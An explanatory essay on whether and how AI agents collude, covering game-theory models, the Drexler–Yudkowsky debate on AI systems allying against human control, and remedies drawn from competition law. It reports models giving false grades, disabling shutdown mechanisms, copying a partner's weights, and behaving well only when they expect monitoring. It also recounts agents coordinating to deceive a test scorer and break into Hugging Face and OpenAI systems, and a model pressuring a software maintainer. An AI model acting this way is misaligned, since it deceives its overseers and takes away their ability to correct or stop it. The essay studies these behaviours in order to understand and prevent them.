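The rules of the contest can make betrayal more attractive than this calculation suggests. In an Arena test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to a page of notes titled *Andon Labs*. If an agent cares only about its rank, it gains nothing from a price agreement that raises everyone's profit equally, whereas taking a sale from a rival both raises its own profit and lowers the rival's. Under such rules, two agents would have more reason to ally against a third than to form a cartel of all three, but they would also have more reason to betray each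 other afterwards.

Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 last with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke truces too. Breaking agreements evidently did not ruin the two leaders, but they may have earned more because they were better at buying and pricing rather than because they betrayed their partners.

The small models in Liar's Bar seem to have kept their pacts for about 30 games, while the far more capable Sol and Opus 5 broke theirs. More capable agents may be quicker to notice when breaking a pact benefits them, which would make them less reliable allies. But the games also differed in that allies in Liar's Bar had a fixed partner and a tool that tied them together, while sellers in the Arena could make a new truce with anyone after breaking the last one.

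## Whether AI systems would side with each other against their developers

Developers can have AI systems check one another's work, but this fails if the systems collude. In 2022, the engineer Eric Drexler and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether advanced systems would collude. Drexler thinks developers can prevent it. Yudkowsky expects highly capable systems to find a way to cooperate no matter how developers set them up.

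### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler restates his argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. It rests on six conditions that developers can influence.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| there are few systems | there are many |
| the scheme survives some defectors | one defector ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
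| they can communicate freely | they have few, limited channels |
| they decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | each decides once and sees little |
| they all know the situation they are in | they lack this knowledge |

Developers often have other reasons to choose the conditions on the right. If several different systems compete to propose plans and several others compete to find flaws in them, the plans should be better than those from one system. People would then choose a plan, and specialised systems would carry it out in small steps. A model that answers each question without remembering earlier ones also gives more consistent results.

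A system with no memory cannot punish a partner for an earlier defection, so this design rules out agreements that depend on repeated dealings. Copies that expect each other to make the same choice could still cooperate. Drexler accepts that copies may support each other's false answers and suggests that developers treat any number of copies as a single source of information.

He claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would prevent collusion, so an arrangement that fails does not refute him. He asks people who think collusion is inevitable to state the assumptions behind that view.

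### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky asks us to imagine twenty systems that are much smarter than people and that would all do better if they all cooperated than if they all defected. He thinks it would be arrogant to expect them to defect just because people had designed the situation to make them defect. They might cooperate by a method nobody had thought of.

He does not offer a proof, and he agrees that some possible group of twenty would include a defector and that developers could probably keep weaker systems from cooperating. But he doubts those weaker systems could do enough to protect people from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler replies that systems with narrow tasks could still be far better than people at engineering, planning and testing defences, which would let people prepare before the stronger systems arrive.

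Yudkowsky also sees a danger in the checking, because systems that try to catch one another lying have to become good at thinking about minds and deception. He would rather build one system that works on a single technical problem and knows as little as possible about either.

### Why different goals don't prevent an alliance

Two AI systems with different goals might still have reason to ally, even though each would use the world's resources differently. They would have no reason to ally in a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

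Suppose that AI systems A and B can either leave people in control or defeat them together, after which each has a 50% chance of ending up in control. If each system cares only about achieving its own goal, its payoff is 1 if it ends up in control and 0 otherwise. Each then expects a payoff of 0.5 from the alliance and 0 from leaving people in control, so both prefer the alliance. The game is not constant-sum, because the two systems' payoffs add up to 1 if they ally and 0 if they leave people in control.

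A would be indifferent to the alliance only if B's success were as bad for A as A's own success is good. A's payoffs would then be 1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 if people stay in control, so the alliance would be worth 0 on average. Yudkowsky thinks that two systems with exactly opposite goals might work against each other, but that developers don't control an AI's goals precisely enough to build such a pair.

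The value of zero for leaving people in control is also an assumption. If people let A pursue its goal to some extent, and A values this at 0.6, it prefers their rule to an even chance of taking over. The argument for an alliance therefore holds only if the systems get little of what they want under human control.

### Whether people could be the ally instead

Another participant in the discussion argued that AI alliances would be temporary, because eventually one member would be strong enough to overpower the other. On this view, people are a third player, and an AI is as likely to ally with them against another AI as it is to join that AI against them.

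This is consistent with the point about constant-sum games. Even if one of the three must end up with everything, any two can still gain at the expense of the third. The payoffs alone don't determine which two will do so. The prospect of a later fight between allies prevents an alliance only if the weaker member expects to lose, as the power model shows.

Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI systems could predict each other well enough to cooperate only with partners that would cooperate in return. He thinks people would be left out because they could not predict the systems in this way. If they could, they would not need many AI systems to watch one another, because they could bargain with a single one or build one they knew would cooperate.

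The other participant replied that systems might use cryptographic proofs to show their goals without revealing everything else about themselves. A system that cared somewhat about people could then find others like it and form an alliance that included people. Nobody can produce such proofs for today's large neural networks. But today's systems can't understand one another either, for the same reason, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI systems learning to understand each other much sooner than people learn to understand them.

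Both sides of the debate also rely on an assumption about how much power people still have over AI systems. If people can still retrain the systems or switch them off, they can reward one that exposes the others, but if they can no longer stop the systems, they have little to offer one that sides with them.

### How sure each system must be of the others

Suppose a system gets a payoff of 1 for reporting honestly on the others. If it stays silent, it gets 2 if all the others stay silent too and 0 if any of them reports. It should then stay silent if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that nobody else will report.

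An AI system needs to be about 71% sure that each of the others will join if there are two others deciding independently, and about 96% sure if there are nineteen. But if the nineteen are copies that always act alike, 50% is enough again. This supports Drexler's emphasis on both large numbers and diversity, since adding more systems does little if they all act alike.

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a system gains nothing by reporting if it is confident that the others will stay silent, so the alliance needs trust but doesn't need punishment to hold it together. Yudkowsky must therefore assume that advanced systems can work out what the others will do, while Drexler must assume that developers can keep them unsure.

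A larger group can also help a conspiracy that does not need everyone to join. One commenter pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because plotters in a larger circle can more easily find enough supporters. If a plot needs five members and each person has a 50% chance of joining, a circle of five has a 3% chance of producing enough plotters, while a circle of twenty has a 99% chance. Adding more AI checkers therefore protects a developer only if any single checker can expose the others.

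### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested whether current models would protect one another from their operators. The researchers gave a model a routine task that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. In some cases, the first model had to grade work that deserved to fail. In others, it had to clear a server that held the second model's weights. Nobody asked it to protect the other model, and it learned only that the other existed and how well the two had worked together.

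All eight models tested sometimes protected a partner model. They gave false grades, disabled shutdown settings, behaved well only when they expected monitoring, or tried to copy the partner's weights elsewhere. They did so more often for cooperative partners, at rates of up to 99%, but also protected partners they recognised as uncooperative.

In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, for example by arguing that its partner deserved an appeal. Having a partner also affected how models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of cases when it knew of a partner, compared with 1% otherwise.

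None of this fits the usual definition of collusion well. The protected model did nothing, and its protector got nothing in return, so neither had a promise to keep. But if the protector's job is to check the other model, the developer gets a false report, just as it would from a conspiracy. An alliance based on this tendency to protect other models would also need no enforcement.

Critics question what the behaviour means. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who was not surprised by it, because models learn from human writing and people tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objected that the study treats models too much like people, saying "models are just doing weird things". Others suspect that the models recognised the scenarios as tests. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes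 an outcome without implying a motive.

The prompts could also have influenced the results. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once the prompts no longer stressed how important their goal was. Song says her team's prompts contained no such language.

An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed that models protect their partners, especially partners they trust, though the rates for some models differed considerably from the original ones. It also tested four models with a human employee in place of the AI partner. The employee would lose their job after a poor grade, and the models protected them about as much as they had protected an AI.

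This suggests a general reluctance to harm a colleague more than loyalty to other AI systems. It does not show whether a model would favour an AI partner over its developer. In both versions, the model misled the person who gave it the task.

It is also unclear whether the tendency grows with capability. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family generally protected their partners less. More reasoning increased this protective behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

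### Systems that accept correction alone but not together

A group of AI systems can also resist its overseer without loyalty or agreement among its members. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the starting point for this theory, models an AI system that is unsure whether an action would be good for a person. The system can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose an AI system is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, so acting is worth 0 on average. If it waits for approval from a person who never makes mistakes, the person will allow the action only when it is worth 1, so waiting is worth 0.5 on average. A system that is uncertain about the action's value therefore has an incentive to keep its off switch.

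Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend this to several systems and to people who make mistakes. They first work out when a single system would wait. If its estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ and β both equal to 1, the system waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it trusts its own judgement more than the person's.

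They then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign, with one manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, so each would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table shows what each agent expects, with Agent 1 first. It omits the option of scrapping a campaign, which neither would choose here.

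| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching its campaign, whatever Agent 2 does. If it waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which Agent 1 expects to do harm. Since Agent 1 will launch, Agent 2 does better by launching too. Both override the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited.

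The agents resist correction here because they fail to cooperate, rather than because they collude. If they could make a binding agreement to wait, both would accept it, and the manager would regain control. Measures that stop AI systems from making agreements could therefore sometimes weaken human oversight.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, because each agent's choice then does not affect how much the other gains by waiting. But a small departure from that sum can bring the problem back. Suppose that σ and β are 1, an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, and two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the agent were alone, it would wait, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If it expects the other agent to act, its own action adds 0.55,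 so it acts.

An earlier version of their paper describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system does better by waiting if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of waiting. Communication could help by making each system more confident that the other will wait.

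These results come from simple models in which the agents choose at the same time, cannot talk, and can override their overseer. They show that testing each system alone is not enough, but they do not show how often real systems would behave this way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI cooperated on a large scale without anyone intending it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another research organisation.

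OpenAI started a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of agents each had to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

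The agents wanted to pass the test by deceiving its automated scorer, and hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. This was unnecessary, because they had already worked out the answers they needed to submit. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them.

The agents organised themselves quickly. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent then assigned work to others, some of which passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the newer agent.

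The agents also developed rules for shared work, such as asking others to hold off or vetoing a plan, but did not always follow them. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another complained that somebody had changed its files after it had asked the others not to. It planned to restore the files and post a veto. METR describes no penalty for whoever had changed them. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some started to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

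In the cases METR examined, agents that tampered with records of their actions wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, not people, so this was not simply a revolt against OpenAI. But the agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and they also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. Agents may therefore side with one another against a developer because its rules get in the way of their work, even if they don't want to be free of the developer.

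Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that agents had already started leaving each other notes during training in May. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The causes OpenAI identified include unauthorised communication and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*. Anderson reports that OpenAI also blames training that taught agents to work under another agent's direction. Such training may have made them too ready to abandon their own task for one that the group gave them.

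### Why no agent raised the alarm

One warning to OpenAI could have exposed the whole operation, but *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that investigators found only a handful of agents that considered sending one, and none that did.

If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, each with a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of no report would have been about one in 170,000. But their decisions were far from independent. About 95% of the agents ran on the same prototype and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they read the same messages. Some justified taking part by noting that their peers were doing it. Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so few of those in the group may have been inclined to object.

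The incident therefore does not refute Drexler, whose proposal calls for diverse systems, some of which have the job of finding fault with the others. These agents were nearly all alike, and none had that job. But the incident does show that developers can wrongly believe they have met one of his conditions, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. It also shows that having many similar agents offers little protection.

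METR's investigation covered more than a thousand very long records, too many to read by hand, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although some of the agents involved had run on that model. In one case, Sol's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no sign that Sol had lied deliberately but could not rule it out. A different model would have been a safer choice, for the reasons Drexler gives.

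### Pressure on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by pressuring its maintainer. Anderson notes that copies of the model in different test runs also coordinated through public websites and used accounts that other agents had created.

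Anderson considers this coordination less serious than OpenAI's case, but it shows that the problem is not limited to one company's models. Anderson suggests that Anthropic probably uses similar training for agents that work under others. This is not confirmed, so it is unclear whether the two cases have the same cause.

### Whether these alliances needed enforcement

An alliance can last without threats or promises when its members have little reason to betray one another, as was the case for the OpenAI agents. Each was trying to pass its own test, and one agent's success did not reduce another's chances. A general method of deceiving the scorer would have helped all of them. An agent lost almost nothing by sharing a useful discovery, but it would have lost its best hope of passing if it had exposed the group.

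Agents with a common interest can still be tempted to free-ride. Some experiments put an agent's own test at risk and produced information that only the other agents could use, so an agent that cared only about its own result would leave those experiments to others.

Suppose an agent has probability p of passing, and an experiment would reduce that to zero but raise the chances of N other agents by g each. A selfish agent would refuse the experiment unless p was already zero. An agent that valued the others' success as much as its own would agree whenever p was less than N × g. With 1,000 other agents and a gain of 0.1 percentage points each, N × g is 1, so it would agree unless it was certain to pass.

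Most of the evidence does not distinguish between these two kinds of agent, because the recruiters looked for agents with little to lose, either because they were running out of budget or because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Axios quotes one that reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Some recruiters pressed these agents hard and asked them to honour their commitments, but they did not threaten to punish anyone.

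Several other agents took risks that still mattered to them. They set up experiments that might have made them fail and would return information only after they had finished. One described this as altruistic. But the agent that first proposed these experiments dropped its own shortly before submitting its answer. It estimated the risk to its result at more than 10% and thought the group would learn little. It was free to back out, so the group's work depended on having enough volunteers.

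Copies of one model can still have conflicting aims, as in Anthropic's coding experiment. In OpenAI's test, the scoring gave the agents a shared interest. If passing had been limited to the best few agents, sharing a useful discovery would have helped a competitor, and the agents would have had a reason to withhold information or mislead one another.

Anderson expects training that rewards agents for their share of a joint result to have similar effects, including free-riding and attempts to hide useful work from other agents. Developers could test this by repeating such an exercise in a sealed environment, once with each agent scored separately and once with only a limited number allowed to pass. If the agents still shared everything in the second version, a common interest in passing could not explain their cooperation.

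## What makes such agreements break down

When hindering C costs 8, the alliance of A and B lasts because both gain from it, expect to meet again, and notice and punish defection. An outsider can weaken each of these conditions by changing the game. Foxabbott and colleagues report theoretical and experimental evidence that three interventions of this general kind reduce collusion.

### Fines

A fine makes the alliance less profitable. Suppose that in each period an authority has a 0.1 chance of discovering the alliance, ending it and fining each member 20. A member that has just defected pays nothing. Let W again be what the alliance is worth to a loyal A beyond permanent competition. A gains 4 per period, pays an expected fine of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and keeps the alliance with probability 0.9, so

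W = 4 − 2 + 0.9δW, which gives W = 2 / (1 − 0.9δ)

Defecting still earns A 6, once. A therefore stays loyal if W is at least 6, or

0.9δ ≥ 2/3, which means δ ≥ 0.74

Without the authority, the threshold for δ was only 1/3. Most of the increase comes from the fine, because an authority that ended the alliance without fining anyone would raise the threshold only to 0.37. If the fine were above 34, even the most patient ally would defect.

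Exempting the defector from the fine also affects the threshold. If A risked the same fine in the period when it defected, defecting would be worth 2 less and the threshold would be 0.56.

### Immunity for the first to report

Leniency programmes undermine the trust between partners. Under the American policy, only the first firm to confess to a cartel escapes criminal prosecution. Suppose a report by A or B always ends the alliance and gets the other fined 20. If both report at once, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows A's payoff minus what it would get under permanent competition, at δ = 0.9, assuming that an agent that reports also stops hindering C.

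| | B stays loyal | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays loyal** | 10.5 | −22 |
| **A reports** | 6 | −10 |

A should stay loyal only if it thinks B is less than 27% likely to report. Without fines or reports, A would stay loyal unless it thought B was more than 94% likely to defect.

Offering leniency to firms that confess can work, as the European truck cartel shows. According to Idowu and colleagues, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined the others €2.93 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated. But we can't infer from one success how many cartels the leniency programme deters, or how many never confess.

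An authority can also pay for reports. In the example, a reward above 4.5 makes reporting better for A even if it trusts B completely. Without the fines, the reward would have to exceed 34. For robots and other agents that act in the physical world, *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that each agent pay a deposit when it joins the system. The system can then use deposits to reward whoever exposes collusion.

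However, the reward must not be so large that A and B can profit by colluding to collect it. Together they gain 8 from one period of hindering C, and a report costs one of them 20, so without a reward they lose 12. If the reward exceeds 12, they can come out ahead by taking turns reporting each other and sharing the money.

### What could replace a fine

A fine changes an agent's behaviour only if it affects something the agent acts on. An operator that pays the fine still has to retrain the agent, change its instructions or take it out of use. Idowu and colleagues describe three penalties that would affect the agent more directly.

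The simplest way to break up collusion is to subtract points from a learning agent's reward. In one experiment, Q-learning programs that set prices for competing platforms lost points whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. This won't work on a language model that is no longer being trained unless the penalty is in its input and the model responds to it.

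An overseer could also take away an agent's tools, memory or communication channels, or temporarily exclude it from the market. The World Bank similarly bars colluding companies from bidding on its projects. In the example, excluding A for five periods would cost it about 111 at δ = 0.9, compared with the fine of 20. But exclusion, like a fine, loses its deterrent effect if the operator can bring the same agent back under a new name.

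### Enforced rules for language models

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with one that a program enforced. Two language model agents ran competing firms that sold the same two goods. Each agent chose how much of each good to produce, and the price of a good fell as their total output of it rose (Cournot competition). The agents could collude by dividing the market so that each firm mostly sold one good.

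The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with the Nash equilibrium. They ran each version of the market 90 times with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs.

In the enforced version, the program monitored the quantities both firms produced. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and could finally suspend a firm. A firm could regain good standing by competing again.

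| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules reduced the average score for all six combinations of models. They worked mostly by correcting the agents, since the program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

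According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a sanction deters collusion if its probability times its size is at least the gain from colluding. In the example with A and B, the gain is 4 and the probability is 0.1, so this condition requires a fine of at least 40. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a fine just above 34 already breaks that alliance because defecting is also an option.

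The study has two weaknesses as a test of fines. The score uses two of the signals that the program penalised, so it would miss firms that switched from specialising to restricting their output of both goods. Agents under the enforced rules also received a notice every round about their status and how to recover, and these notices may have changed their behaviour as much as the fines did.

A written ban on collusion may still work in other markets. In this study, the ban made GPT-5 Mini collude more, raising its score from 2.93 to 3.60. But in a pricing game in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, telling the same model to avoid collusion lowered its prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it.

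### Collusion that outlasts its reward

All these remedies assume that agents stop colluding once it no longer benefits them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this assumption on pairs of agents that checked each other's programming work. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after receiving the complete log. The logs were too long to send, so both agents should have rejected everything. But agents earned points for correct verdicts, so approving usually benefited them.

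Cahyono waited until both agents had approved each other's work in two episodes, then saved their history and continued it under different conditions. Cahyono used 15 histories for each model. The table shows how often both agents then broke the rule.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
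| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was 10 points, the same as the reward for a correct verdict, so it roughly cancelled the gain from approving. This makes it a weak test of how a large fine would work. The penalty had a clearer effect on GPT-6-Luna when a message named the violation, which suggests that explaining a sanction to a language model can matter more than imposing it.

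The agents had little reason to betray each other in this game, because approving good work was in each agent's interest whatever its partner did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rule-breaking can become a habit, but weak evidence about alliances that need enforcement. The most reliable remedy was to remove the original cause by allowing complete logs to be sent. The colluding agents then rejected deliberately faulty work in 133 of 135 cases.

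### Changing partners

Rotation attacks the expectation of meeting again. Suppose a platform draws A's partner at random each period from n candidates, and only partners that A has cheated punish it. Defecting gains A 2 now and costs it 4 in about one of every n later periods. A stays loyal if

4δ / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ n / (n + 2)

With three candidates, δ must be at least 0.6, and with ten, at least 0.83. An agent with a δ of 0.9 would keep cooperating unless there were more than 18 candidates. If the candidates can tell one another who has cheated, and all of them punish the cheater, the threshold falls back to 1/3. Rotation therefore breaks up collusion best when agents also change their names or cannot see one another's records.

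Changing partners can also disrupt collusion that does not rely on punishment. Arslan and colleagues found that sellers whose partners changed earned less even when rivals' prices were hidden.

Replacing only one partner may not end the collusion. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a copy with no memory of the collusion. After the reward ended, the newcomer never broke the rule, but the remaining agent still did in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While the reward continued, the pair often started colluding again. With Gemini, 13 of 15 pairs did so within five episodes, compared with four of 15 when both agents were new.

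### Hiding what partners do

An alliance also weakens if its members can't tell whether a partner has defected. With sealed bids, for example, a cartel member can undercut the others and win the contract before they find out. The European Commission got container shipping companies, without fining them, to stop announcing planned price rises, which had let them signal to one another.

Designers of AI markets could make collusion harder by delaying information about competitors or publishing only totals. Language model sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* charged 22% more than the competitive price when both could see each other's past prices, but only 7% more when only one could see the other's. The seller with more information noticed that its rival never responded to its prices, so it undercut the rival.

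Hiding information has a cost, since customers and regulators use the same prices to compare sellers and look for cartels.

### Diversity among systems

Some differences between agents make it harder for them to agree. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* compares several of these differences, mostly using models with 32 billion parameters.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
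| Two similar, patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three similar models | 36% |
| Four similar models | 11% |
| Five similar models | 3% |

A difference in size between the models did not stop the collusion, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices. Adding a third seller did not stop it either, but with five sellers no stable collusion emerged in 1,000 rounds.

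Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent collusion. In the Cournot market without rules, mixed pairs had an average collusion score of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. Cahyono also replaced one colluding agent with a different model while the reward continued, and collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

An agreement fails if its least patient member would defect, but the members can sometimes prevent this by adjusting the terms. If A's δ is 0.9 and B's is 0.3, for example, B is too impatient to keep an equal deal, but both would keep one in which B hinders C only every second period.

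A new competitor that has not joined an agreement can also upset it. Three French mobile operators had avoided offering cheap plans. When Free Mobile entered the market in 2012, the three launched low-cost brands to compete with it.

### Removing the threat of punishment

If A no longer expects B to retaliate, it has a strong reason to defect. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* presents CURB, a training method that aims to remove this expectation. CURB measures how much an agent's behaviour after its rival cooperates differs from its behaviour after its rival defects, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It multiplies this difference by a penalty strength λ and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

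In the example, suppose B always hinders C after A cooperates and never does after A defects. The difference is 1, so B loses λ in every period, even if A never defects. The alliance earns B 4 more per period than competition does, so B would do better to compete if λ is above 4.

The penalty does not apply to two sellers that always charge the monopoly price, because they never react to each other. CURB therefore also gives each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate, which teaches the agent that undercutting is profitable.

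In tests on Q-learning programs in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, CURB with λ = 0.2 cut the programs' share of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring from 88% to 0.3%. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone did almost nothing.

With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring collusion close to zero. The same value worked in a Cournot market. CURB also greatly reduced collusion among programs that used neural networks instead of tables.

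The mathematical guarantee covers only two players and shows only that no stable arrangement can depend on punishment. It does not rule out high prices that last for other reasons, such as habit. CURB also changes how an agent learns, so somebody has to make the agent's owner use it. An owner that profits from collusion would have no reason to use it voluntarily, and an agent that never retaliates may be easy for other agents to exploit.

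Banerjee (2023), in *Combating Algorithmic Collusion*, proposes a way to remove the threat of punishment without changing the agents. The platform promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Each seller should then want to be first, so prices should fall without the platform having to pay.

In the case of A and B, the platform would promise A a payment of 4 per period if B stopped cooperating after A defected. A would then gain 2 by defecting and lose nothing later, however patient it was. But if A and B could fake an alliance and its collapse, they could collect the payments without hindering C.

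### What these measures cost

The same measures can also prevent useful cooperation. CURB penalises any agent that responds to a rival's defection, including one that uses tit-for-tat to keep up a fair exchange. Its designers suggest defining defection so that the penalty applies only to coordination that harms outsiders, but this requires knowing in advance which coordination will harm them. Rotation prevents teams from learning to work together, and limits on communication make it harder to divide up a task. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1*, a workshop summary, also warns that work against collusion could produce tools for surveillance.

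Rewards for exposing a partner invite false reports, and rivals are tempted to accuse each other even without a reward. If A is suspended for five periods, B and C share its contracts and get 45 each per period instead of 30. At δ = 0.9, this is worth about 55 to each. If the authority believed one false report in ten, it would have to charge about 6 for each rejected report to make lying unprofitable. If it believed half, it would have to charge about 55, which would also discourage honest agents without proof from reporting.

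AI agents may find it especially hard to provide that proof. Idowu and colleagues point out that a human informant can hand over emails, while an agent may offer only a summary or an estimate that nobody can check. An agent that has learned to collude without any concept of collusion may have nothing to report.

Rewards and immunity also fail if the systems share a goal. Suppose A values B's payoff as much as its own. At δ = 0.9, the alliance is worth 21 to the two of them together. Hindering C once more and then reporting B would bring them a total of 8 plus the reward, minus B's fine of 20, so A would report B only for a reward above 33. That is far above 12, the level at which selfish agents could start colluding just to collect the reward. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had a shared interest of this kind, and an offer of immunity might not have led any of them to report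 the others.

### What competition law covers

Competition law can punish companies that jointly exclude a rival. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Klor's* (1959), the Supreme Court treated a boycott by a retailer and its suppliers as illegal in itself, even though the victim was a single small shop. Since 1985, courts have mostly reserved this strict treatment for groups that have market power or control something the rival needs to compete. In other cases, they weigh the harm against any benefits.

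European Union law covers agreements and looser "concerted practices". It also forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, which several companies can hold jointly.

If two companies told their agents to drive out a third, these rules would apply as usual. Autonomous agents can fall outside them in several ways:

- **There may be no agreement.** American courts require evidence of more than parallel behaviour. If hindering C costs less than 6, A and B each do it independently, which is legal unless the acts themselves break some other law. Agents that learn to hinder a rival without communicating may be in the same position.
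- **The agents may belong to one company.** The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other. Copies of a system that one company runs would probably count as a single party too. The company could still be liable for monopolising a market, but only if it had or was close to gaining a monopoly.
- **The target may not be a competitor in a market.** Agents that mislead an overseer or sabotage another agent's test results may harm their developer without restraining trade.

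Messages between agents could serve as evidence of an agreement, but it is less clear whether courts would treat a deal between two programs as a deal between their owners if no person knew of it.

One way to deal with collusion is to target the information sharing that makes it possible, as the US Department of Justice did in its 2024 case against the software company RealPage. The department accused RealPage of helping landlords coordinate rents through its pricing software, although the landlords had not explicitly agreed to do so.

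Authorities can also negotiate settlements that change conduct. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) covers such settlements, along with measures to contain collusion that authorities cannot tackle directly. For AI agents, a settlement could require a platform to rotate partners or stop showing competitors' prices, without anyone having to prove what the agents intended.
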